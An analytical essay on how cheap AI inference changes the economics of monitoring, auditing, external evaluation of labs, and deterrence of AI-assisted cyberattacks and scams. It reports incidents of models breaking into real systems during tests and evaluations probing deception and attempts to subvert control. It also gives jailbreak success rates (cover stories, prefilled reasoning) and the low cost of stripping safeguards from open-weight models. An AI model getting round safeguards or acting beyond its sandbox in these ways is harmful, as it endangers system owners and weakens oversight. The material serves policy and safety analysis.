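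Companies that sell access to open-weight models can probably least afford monitoring, because their customers choose partly by price. A host whose monitoring added 20 percent to its costs would have to charge more than a host that didn't monitor, and its customers would see no benefit. Customers who object to monitoring can also download the model and run it themselves. Price competition doesn't rule out monitoring, but it favors monitors that add very little to the cost, such as probes. The evidence that these work comes mainly from detecting dangerous content, not from following what agents do.

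## What stays expensive in auditing when AI reading is cheap?

People make up most of the cost of a monitoring system as soon as they review even a tiny share of what it reads. Suppose a small classifier checks every item for $0.0001. A larger model checks the 2 percent that look suspicious, at $0.01 each, and a person reviews the 0.05 percent that still look bad. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, it costs $5. The average cost per item is:

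$0.0001 + (0.02 × $0.01) + (0.0005 × $5) = $0.0028

Human review accounts for $0.0025 of the $0.0028 total, or 89 percent. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by about 10 percent, to $0.00253. The $5 cost per review is an assumption, and probably a low one for AI agents, since a reviewer might need hours to follow what an agent did in a long session.

The gap between inference and review costs widens as people use AI more. At a million items a month, this system costs $300 in inference and $2,500 in reviewers' time. If prices fall tenfold and people respond by using AI 20 times as much, the inference cost doubles to $600, but the review cost rises to $50,000. The 10,000 reviews a month would take about five full-time reviewers.

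A developer can save much more by using cheap inference to replace some of the reviewers. After the tenfold fall in prices, 10 cents buys as much computing as a dollar did before. The developer could spend 10 cents on an AI investigation of each item that would otherwise go to a person. If the AI cleared four in five of these items, the average cost per item would drop to about $0.0006, a fifth of the original figure. But nobody rechecks the items the AI clears, so the saving is only worth having if the AI is usually right.

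### Why most alarms are false

Most of the items that reach a reviewer are harmless, because serious harm is rare and even a good monitor makes mistakes. The share of alarms that are real is:

share real = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

In the formula, h is the share of items that are harmful, d is the share of harmful items that the monitor catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. The table applies the formula to 10 million items, assuming that the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful items and flags 0.05 percent of harmless ones. The 0.05 percent figure is about the rate at which Anthropic's best classifier system refuses ordinary requests.

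| Harmful items | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Review cost per harmful item found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 64% | $8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | $283 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% | $28,000 |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the items in every row are harmless. In the middle row, a reviewer sees about 56 false alarms for each real alarm and may well start to skim.

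A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, 81 of the 90 real alarms in the middle row and only two or three of the 5,000 false ones would reach a person. If it instead repeated one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms, about 500 would reach a person, and only 14 percent of the alarms that person saw would be real. Whether the two monitors make different mistakes therefore matters much more than what they cost to run.

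In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured setup had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic used an AI agent to gather about 141,000 transcripts, then found the three incidents by scanning them. The agent's search missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

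Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At the prices in the example above, the two stages would have cost about $140,000, though many transcripts are probably long enough to raise the total.

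Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent had sent its alarms straight to people, they would have had about 240,000 false alarms to review. At five minutes each, that is about ten years' work for one person. Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of the scan, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The July scan had failed at an earlier step, when the agent chose which transcripts to read. Cheap reading helps prevent that kind of mistake, because a company that can afford to scan nearly everything has fewer choices to make about what to read.

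### When is an audit worth its cost?

The economics of auditing owes a lot to Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, a paper about insurance and loans. The paper models people whose wealth depends partly on luck. They would gain by insuring one another, but each person's wealth is known only to that person unless somebody pays to verify it.

The model helps explain why so many loans require a fixed repayment. A lender who is repaid in full doesn't need to know how well the borrower's business did. The lender pays for an investigation only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, and the prospect of one discourages false claims.

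An audit is worthwhile when the chance of a problem, multiplied by the loss the audit would avoid, exceeds the cost of the audit. A $500 audit that could prevent a $1 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of a problem is above 1 in 2,000. At $50, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000, so it would make sense to audit many systems that look fairly safe. This is a good reason to expect cheap inference to improve oversight. But if people account for $400 of the $500, a tenfold fall in inference prices lowers the cost only to $410 and the threshold only to about 1 in 2,400.

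Safety claims are also harder to audit cheaply than loans. A dishonest borrower reports bad news, which is unusual, so the lender rarely has to investigate. But a dishonest AI developer reports that its model is safe, as honest developers usually do, so the auditor has to examine reassuring reports as well as alarming ones.

Townsend's model assumes that whoever pays for verification learns the truth. It also assumes that the lender can do something with the answer, because the contract specifies who gets what. An AI auditor can count on neither, so the rule needs two more terms:

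chance of a problem × chance the audit finds it × chance someone acts on it × loss avoided > cost of the audit

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a problem that would cost $10 million. An audit that always finds the problem, and whose findings the developer always acts on, is worth $100,000. If the audit finds only half of such problems, and the developer acts on only a fifth of what it finds, the audit is worth $10,000. An audit that can't find the problem is worth nothing, even if it is free, and it can do harm if the developer releases a model because it passed.

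Current audits may often miss problems. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the breach at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also warns that models may recognize when they are being evaluated.

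AI safety also lacks agreed methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also observes that companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Without an equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors use, an AI auditor mostly has to work out what to check.

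Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. If evaluators tested specific safety claims, as monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed for monitoring, a developer would at least find it harder to ignore evidence against its own claims.

### Will people's time become the bottleneck?

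Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to do, checking the work becomes the scarce input to the economy. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome becomes clear ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate falls sharply as computing becomes more abundant, but the cost to verify stays high because it doesn't depend on computing. It does depend on time, because somebody has to answer for the result until any error comes to light. A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a startup was a good bet.

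Experience makes an expert faster, but it may raise the expert's wage by a larger factor. Suppose checking speed is proportional to experience, while wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then checks work four times as fast but costs eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for expert checking where failure would do them serious harm, as in health care, finance and defense. Elsewhere they expect companies to check samples of AI output or use it unchecked. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because AI will do the routine work that junior staff now learn from, and experts who correct AI systems produce the data that trains their replacements.

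The model is theoretical, and its main conclusion follows largely from the assumption that verification takes human time. *Execution and Evaluation* gives a simple way to see how much depends on that assumption. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), machines can do a share m of the checking at any scale, and people with a fixed amount of time do the rest. When people can't keep up, the share of output that gets checked is:

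share checked = m + (1 − m) × (people's capacity ÷ the human work needed to check everything)

If machines can do 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share of checking that gets done is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If output doubles and people's time stays the same, the share falls to 40 percent, and with further growth it approaches the 20 percent that machines can do. But if machines can do 90 percent of the checking, the same doubling leaves more than 92 percent done, and if they can do all of it, the share stays at 100 percent however much output grows.

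The main question is therefore how much checking AI can do, which depends on the task. Catalini and colleagues accept that some checks are easy. For example, people can confirm a mathematical proof without knowing how an AI found it. For harder checks, they say AI verification could be very cheap but call it an illusion, because an AI that checks another AI may have the same blind spots. More work would then pass inspection while the number of undetected errors grew. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it.

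There is some evidence that AI can check difficult work well. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares ways for models to judge solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American undergraduates. One method polls a model many times and counts the votes. Another, OSVerify, breaks a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and tests whether each is real. Both had to keep false negatives to 5 percent or less and used about 128,000 tokens per solution. Voting identified 41 percent of the true negatives, OSVerify 86 percent, and a version of OSVerify with a specially trained model 95 percent.

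At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prices, 128,000 tokens cost between 22 and 45 cents, far less than an hour of a mathematician's time. Voting did worse on the same budget, which suggests that a better method can matter more than extra computing. But a proof is either valid or not, and it isn't written to fool the checker, so the result is only weak evidence that a model could tell whether an agent had a hidden purpose.

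AI checking also adds to inference costs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tests coding agents that generate alternative actions and use a verifier to choose among them. Agents that did this at every step and acted as their own verifier cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much to run as agents without verification. With a small verifier running on local hardware, they cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. Verification can offset some of this cost by helping the agent finish in fewer steps. An agent that verified 15 percent of its own steps would need to shorten the job by 22 percent to break even, and the largest reductions in the tests were 17 and 19 percent. With the small local verifier, a 10 percent reduction would be enough. These costs fall with the price of inference, so in the long run they are a smaller obstacle than the cost of people.

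Another objection, from *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026), is that even if AI could check its own output perfectly, high-stakes fields such as medicine would need a person who understands the result and accepts responsibility for using it. That may be true, but people often take responsibility for things they haven't read in full. An accountant, for example, signs off on a company's books after checking a sample of transactions. So the need for a responsible person doesn't mean that human working hours must grow in proportion to AI output.

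It is less clear whether companies will pay for enough checking of either kind. Catalini and colleagues think they won't, because much of the benefit goes to others, which is also why developers may spend too little on monitoring. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents waste some of their effort chasing a score instead of doing useful work. Owners can pay for verification that reduces the waste, and they don't necessarily buy too little. When every firm verifies more, useful output grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. If this were the only effect, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. But if misbehaving agents create a risk that all firms share, society gains when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. The case for making companies verify more is therefore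 strongest for dangers that could spread from one company to others.

### What does it cost to test a model?

Running standard tests on AI agents is cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 test runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours.

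*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the leaderboard's total cost at about $46,000 after later additions. Testing one agent on all the study's benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees to the companies that run the models, about the cost of a software engineer for a day. Testing new models can cost more, because the best ones have become more expensive to run, but repeating an old test on an old model only gets cheaper.

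The cost of testing rises quickly when testers look for rare behavior. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, which costs about $55,000 at $1.84 a run. For behavior that occurs once in a million runs, they would need about 3 million runs, at a cost of $5.5 million. If inference were ten times cheaper, those 3 million runs would cost about $550,000, which many more organizations could afford. Cheap inference probably helps auditors most when they test for rare behavior, provided that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

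Someone still has to design the tests, judge whether they resemble real use and decide what the results mean. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for its evaluations, risk assessments and investigations, enough to pay for the whole leaderboard more than 1,700 times.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and this work mainly requires expert staff and trust. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. One reason was that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The other was that it wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which means,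 among other things, that they own no shares in the company they evaluate.

According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the METR team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

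OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

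Apollo's project alone comes to 24 months of skilled work. At an assumed $25,000 a month for salary and overhead, that is $600,000, or 15 times what the leaderboard cost to run, not counting the OpenAI staff needed to answer questions and prepare access. The supply of qualified people may be a tighter limit than money, since METR is already working with both companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program and its choice of partners but argues that the program falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The terms of access limit what an evaluator can learn, and a company can keep those terms narrow even if reading documents becomes cheap.

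METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims to support its view that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

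Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. A cheap AI reviewer working from the public version would have missed those examples, however carefully it read.

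METR had much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

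Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning themselves.

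## Does cheaper inference make misuse harder to deter?

Cheaper inference makes misuse harder to deter, mainly because a model can do the attacker's work, and the cost of that work used to protect most small targets. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that introduced a formal economics of crime, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. For an attacker who cares only about the average result, an attempt pays if:

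success rate × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of capture × penalty

Suppose a scam succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and brings in $1,000 when it does, or $1 per attempt on average. If each attempt takes $4 of someone's time, the scammer loses $3 per attempt even without any police action. If a model does the job for 5 cents, the scammer makes 95 cents per attempt, and the scam is worthwhile unless the expected punishment per attempt is greater than that. If the chance of capture is 1 in 100,000 per attempt, the penalty would have to be worse for the scammer than losing $95,000.

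| Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt, before punishment | Lowest success rate that pays, for a $1,000 gain | Smallest gain that pays, at 1 success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | −$3.00 | 1 in 250 | $4,000 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 |
| $0.05 | $0.95 | 1 in 20,000 | $50 |
| $0.005 | $0.995 | 1 in 200,000 | $5 |

For this scam, profit changes most when a model replaces the person. Another tenfold fall in token prices adds less than 5 cents to the profit per attempt. That fall matters more for victims who have little money or are hard to fool, because it makes them worth attacking too. Some of the attacker's costs don't fall with token prices. For example, if moving the stolen money takes $300 of labor after each success, the profit per attempt is 65 cents instead of 95.

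In Becker's model, a government can catch fewer people and still deter the same number of crimes by raising the penalty in proportion, which saves money on police. That doesn't help much against online attackers in countries that won't arrest them, because the penalty can't be imposed. Becker also cites studies of American states which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of serious crimes more than the severity of the punishment did. Hackers may be getting harder to catch, because they increasingly build new software for each target, according to analysts quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). This makes it harder for investigators to recognize a group by its tools. Investigators can use cheap inference too, but Becker's figures show that wages made up 85 to 90 percent of American police costs in the 1960s,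 and AI will cut those costs only where it replaces some of the investigators' work.

Speed weakens deterrence further. Suppose again that the chance of capture is 1 in 100,000 per attempt, and that the scammer would give up $500,000 to avoid the punishment. The expected punishment is $5 per attempt, so a single attempt isn't worth the risk. But a court punishes a person for the whole campaign, and a scammer with AI could make a million attempts before the police finish their first investigation. The police will almost certainly catch the scammer eventually, but by then the campaign will have earned $950,000, which is more than the $500,000 punishment. The campaign is therefore profitable unless the court takes the money back or makes the sentence much longer for a bigger crime.

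### What do AI-assisted attacks cost?

The best-measured case is theft from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested AI agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent had up to an hour with a contract's code and a simulated copy of the blockchain. An attack counted only if the agent ended with more money than it started with.

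OpenAI's GPT-5 went through all the contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each. It found two flaws and took an average of $1,847 from each, for a profit of $109 per flaw. In Becker's terms, the success rate was 0.07 percent, and the average attempt brought in about $1.30, for a profit of less than 8 cents. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10,000 on each attempt would have made the attacks unprofitable. If inference were ten times cheaper, an attempt would cost 12 cents and earn a profit of $1.17, and deterring it would take about 15 times as much expected punishment.

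Two flaws are far too few to establish a success rate, and the profit leaves out the researchers' time. The gains are also very uneven. When Xiao and colleagues ran agents on contracts that thieves had robbed in 2025, the agents could have taken up to $4.6 million, but two contracts accounted for 92 percent of it. This pattern suits an attacker with cheap inference, who can search every contract and wait for a rare large prize. But the attacker has to be quick. Four days after the agents found one of the two new flaws, someone else used it to steal about $1,000.

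A successful attack gets cheaper as token prices fall and better models need fewer tokens. Over four generations of Claude, spanning about six months, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by roughly two thirds. Better models also succeed more often. In a 2026 update of the benchmark, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organizations, beat every other model it tested.

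Breaking into a company's network is harder to price. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and gave each model 100 million tokens per attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post that collects AISI's results, reports that an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. None of these models finished the attack.

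Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Its tokens cost five times as much as Opus's, so Crosley estimates that an attempt cost a few hundred dollars. At $425 an attempt, a completed attack would cost about $1,400, close to the price of 20 hours of work at $60 an hour. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, which would halve the cost, and Anthropic has since charged 60 percent less per token for its successor, Mythos 5. As a rough guess, a completed attack would cost less than $300 if Mythos 5 did equally well with the same number of tokens. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the attacker started inside it.

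Some attacks are already so cheap that the human labor they still require costs about as much as the inference. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic had a small open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, turn the public details of a security fix for Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The model ran for eight hours, which cost $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on it, which would cost $20 at $60 an hour. Free inference would therefore only roughly halve the total cost.

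On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using agent software that security testers built to probe their clients' defenses. They run it on cheap open models or on closed models to which resellers illegally sell access. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

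### How quickly does a price barrier decay?

Some attacks are still too expensive for most criminals, but that protection won't last as inference gets cheaper. HAWK is a method of signing digital messages that the US government was considering as a standard because it should resist quantum computers. It had held up through two years of expert review when the AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of inference.

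If the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, a barrier of P dollars lasts until the price reaches the attacker's budget, B:

years = ln(P ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

Careful studies of benchmark prices have found that they fall roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 cost would fall to $10,000 to $20,000 after one year and $1,000 to $4,000 after two. An attacker with $1,000 could afford the work after two to three years.

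Those rates come from standard tests, and nobody knows whether the cost of research discoveries falls at the same rate. Discovery also took about a week of a researcher's time, which would cost $2,400 at $60 an hour and wouldn't get cheaper. After two years, the researcher could cost as much as the inference.

A discovery also differs from a scam because only the first person to make it has to pay for it. Anthropic published working code for its HAWK attack, so anyone can now repeat it without the $100,000 of research. This time publication did no harm, because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, Anthropic had warned its designers in June, a month before publishing, and the attack remains impractical against the larger key sizes. The high cost helped by giving a company that wanted to report the flaw a head start over people who might exploit it.

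Attackers also have an easier time checking their results, because they can run an attack to see whether it works, even if they don't understand it. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. That attack is too slow to run in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

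### Can defenders outspend attackers?

Defenders can also lower the attacker's success rate, even when nobody can punish the attacker. The NCSC's officials wrote that nearly everything they had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice", such as installing updates and controlling who has access to what. None of the weaknesses was new. The tools are also easy to detect because they create a lot of noise on a network, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

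The statement is encouraging, but these organizations could have fixed their weaknesses and hadn't. Good practice also protects networks better than it protects people, because an update closes a security hole for everybody who installs it, but some people will always fall for a convincing message. In the scam example, training that cut the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25,000 would make an attempt worth 4 cents, less than the 5 cents it costs. If inference then became ten times cheaper, the success rate would have to fall below 1 in 200,000 for the scam to lose money.

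For software, cheap inference also helps defenders, since a company can use the same models to search its own code for flaws. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that security therefore becomes a contest of budgets, in which a company has to spend more tokens finding flaws in its system than attackers spend exploiting them. "Proof of work" is the term for the contest among Bitcoin miners. Breunig based the argument on AISI's finding that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Crosley shows that his estimate of $12,500 per attempt was far too high because it priced every token at the output rate.

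Breunig thinks lower prices don't end the contest between attackers and defenders, because both can buy more tokens with the same money. An attacker's budget depends on what a successful attack is worth. Breunig accepts that this would change if extra searching stopped turning up new flaws.

A simple model shows how much depends on that exception. Suppose T tokens give a searcher a 63 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, and each further T tokens give the same chance if the flaw is still hidden. The defender searches first, with D tokens, and fixes whatever turns up. The attacker then searches with A tokens. The chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is:

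chance = e^(−D/T) × (1 − e^(−A/T))

| Tokens each side can afford | Chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × T | 9% |
| 0.7 × T | 25% |
| 3 × T | 5% |
| 10 × T | 0.005% |

If the attacker and defender have equal, constant budgets, falling prices help the attacker first and the defender later. The same is true if the defender spends less. When the attacker can afford ten times as many tokens, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is 37 percent if the defender can afford T tokens, but 0.005 percent after prices fall another tenfold. Breunig's contest of budgets therefore fits the early stage, when many flaws remain, but may not describe the final outcome.

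The model assumes that the defender searches before the attacker does, fixes every flaw and adds no new ones. Most software changes constantly, however, which can introduce new flaws. The model also assumes that enough searching would eventually find any flaw, but weak AI models can miss some flaws however long they search. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's simulated attack and then stalled. The programmer antirez tried weak models on a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and found that they recognized suspicious pieces of code without understanding how the pieces combined into a real problem. He concludes that better models and earlier access to them will decide the contest between attackers and defenders, not the amount of computing.

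Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before comparable models became public. Crosley quotes Anthropic's claim that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says the model has found thousands of serious flaws, some in major operating systems and web browsers.

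Breunig expects open-source software to benefit most from this kind of search, because many companies can share the cost. If 1,000 companies each spent $100 checking a library they all used, an attacker would be up against $100,000 worth of checking. He admits that attackers will also spend more on a popular library, because it is a more valuable target.

People still have to sort and fix what the models find. AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens to test its own research platform, but it needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important findings from the noise. The NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux operating system's core project had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). When that article came out, on November 3, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in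 exploitation. The increase the NCSC reported three weeks later involved old weaknesses, so it doesn't show that attackers are using the newly found ones.

Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, as the Chrome example shows. If a model needs eight hours to turn a published fix into an attack, a company that takes 30 days to install updates could be exposed for more than 29 days.

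Defenders also can't use AI in the same way attackers can, according to the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker's failed attempt costs a few cents, while a defender's agent that mistakenly shuts down a hospital's computers could do as much harm as an attack. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

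### What can a provider do?

A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the attacker's costs without catching anybody. It can detect suspicious requests, ban the accounts that send them and check the identity of new customers. Each ban forces the attacker to get another account:

added cost per attempt = cost of a new account ÷ attempts before the ban

If a new account costs the scammer $50 in stolen documents and setup time, and the provider bans it after 100 attempts, the account adds 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. That is ten times the cost of the inference, but the scam still earns 45 cents per attempt. If the provider bans the account after 40 attempts, the added cost is $1.25 per attempt and the scam loses money. Faster detection and stricter identity checks both help, and the monitoring uses perhaps 1 to 20 percent of the provider's computing, based on Anthropic's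 and OpenAI's figures. Illegal resellers weaken these controls because one reseller can pass an identity check and then serve many criminals.

None of this works when the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware. There is no account to ban, and the developer can't see the requests. The model's own refusals don't offer much protection. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a stronger relative of GLM-5.2 whose weights became public in August 2026, a cover story got past its safeguards 64 percent of the time, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92 percent of the time. A team that had never tried to remove a model's safeguards before did so permanently for about $4,400 of chip time. Several developers published versions without safeguards within days of the release.

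An attacker who uses an open-weight model only has to accept slightly older capabilities. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. The gap seems wider in cybersecurity, though estimates vary. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Crosley reports that AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and that the US government's AI testing center put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in September.

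The head start from restricting a model can be short. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On Anthropic's own test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. So refusing access to a model delays misuse of its abilities by months, and defenders have to use that time.

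Once a model's weights are public, the remaining controls are outside the model. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check their customers' identities, though they often can't tell what the chips are doing. Banks can stop payments to scammers, and police can go after the people who move the money. These measures also work against scammers who don't use AI, and they don't depend on the price of inference.

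### Do limits on computing power help?

Governments can also try to limit who gets computing power, for example by controlling exports of AI chips or by regulating developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. Such limits do little to stop misuse of an ability that is already cheap to run. GLM-5.3 takes up about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one server with eight H100 chips. Renting those chips cost about $24 an hour in late November 2026. Epoch AI's typical large data center has about 600,000 chips, so an attacker with eight would go undetected under rules written for sites that size. At 5 cents an attempt, that server could make about 4 million attempts a year.

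Raising the price of computing for everyone would also be a weak deterrent. If a tax tripled the price of inference, the scammer's cost would rise from 5 cents to 15, and the scam would still earn 85 cents per attempt. The tax would stop attacks that are barely profitable, such as GPT-5's thefts from smart contracts, where a price increase of about 6 percent would have wiped out the profit. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling 5-fold to 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would return to its pre-tax level in five to eight months, and ordinary users would still be paying the tax.

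Limits on computing are more likely to affect who gets a new ability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of getting more from each unit of computing. More people can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and those who already have a lot of computing can train even better models (the performance effect). Dangerous abilities will therefore usually appear first at the companies with the most computing, and then spread. A government that oversees those few companies gets some warning, but it also has to prepare for the time when everybody has the ability.

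Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if developers get new abilities by having a model do more computing on each question, rules based on the computing used in training will miss part of the increase. Public weights would also become less dangerous, because few people could afford to run the model at full strength. The HAWK result fits this second point. Even a criminal group with a copy of Mythos Preview's weights would have needed a great deal of computing to find the attack, though less than $100,000 worth if it paid only for chips. By the formula above, that protection would last a year or two against a group with $10,000 to spend, and less against a government.

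A limit on computing can further delay widespread misuse of a new ability, but the NCSC's evidence suggests many organizations wouldn't use the extra time well. The attackers it described in November got in through weaknesses their victims could have fixed before Mythos Preview existed.

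## When does it become affordable to read everything people write?

Anyone who already has the text can afford to have a model read it. Suppose 100 million people each write 13,000 tokens a day, or about 10,000 English words. At $0.10 per million input tokens, a small model could read all of it for $130,000 a day, or about $47 million a year, which is 47 cents per person per year.

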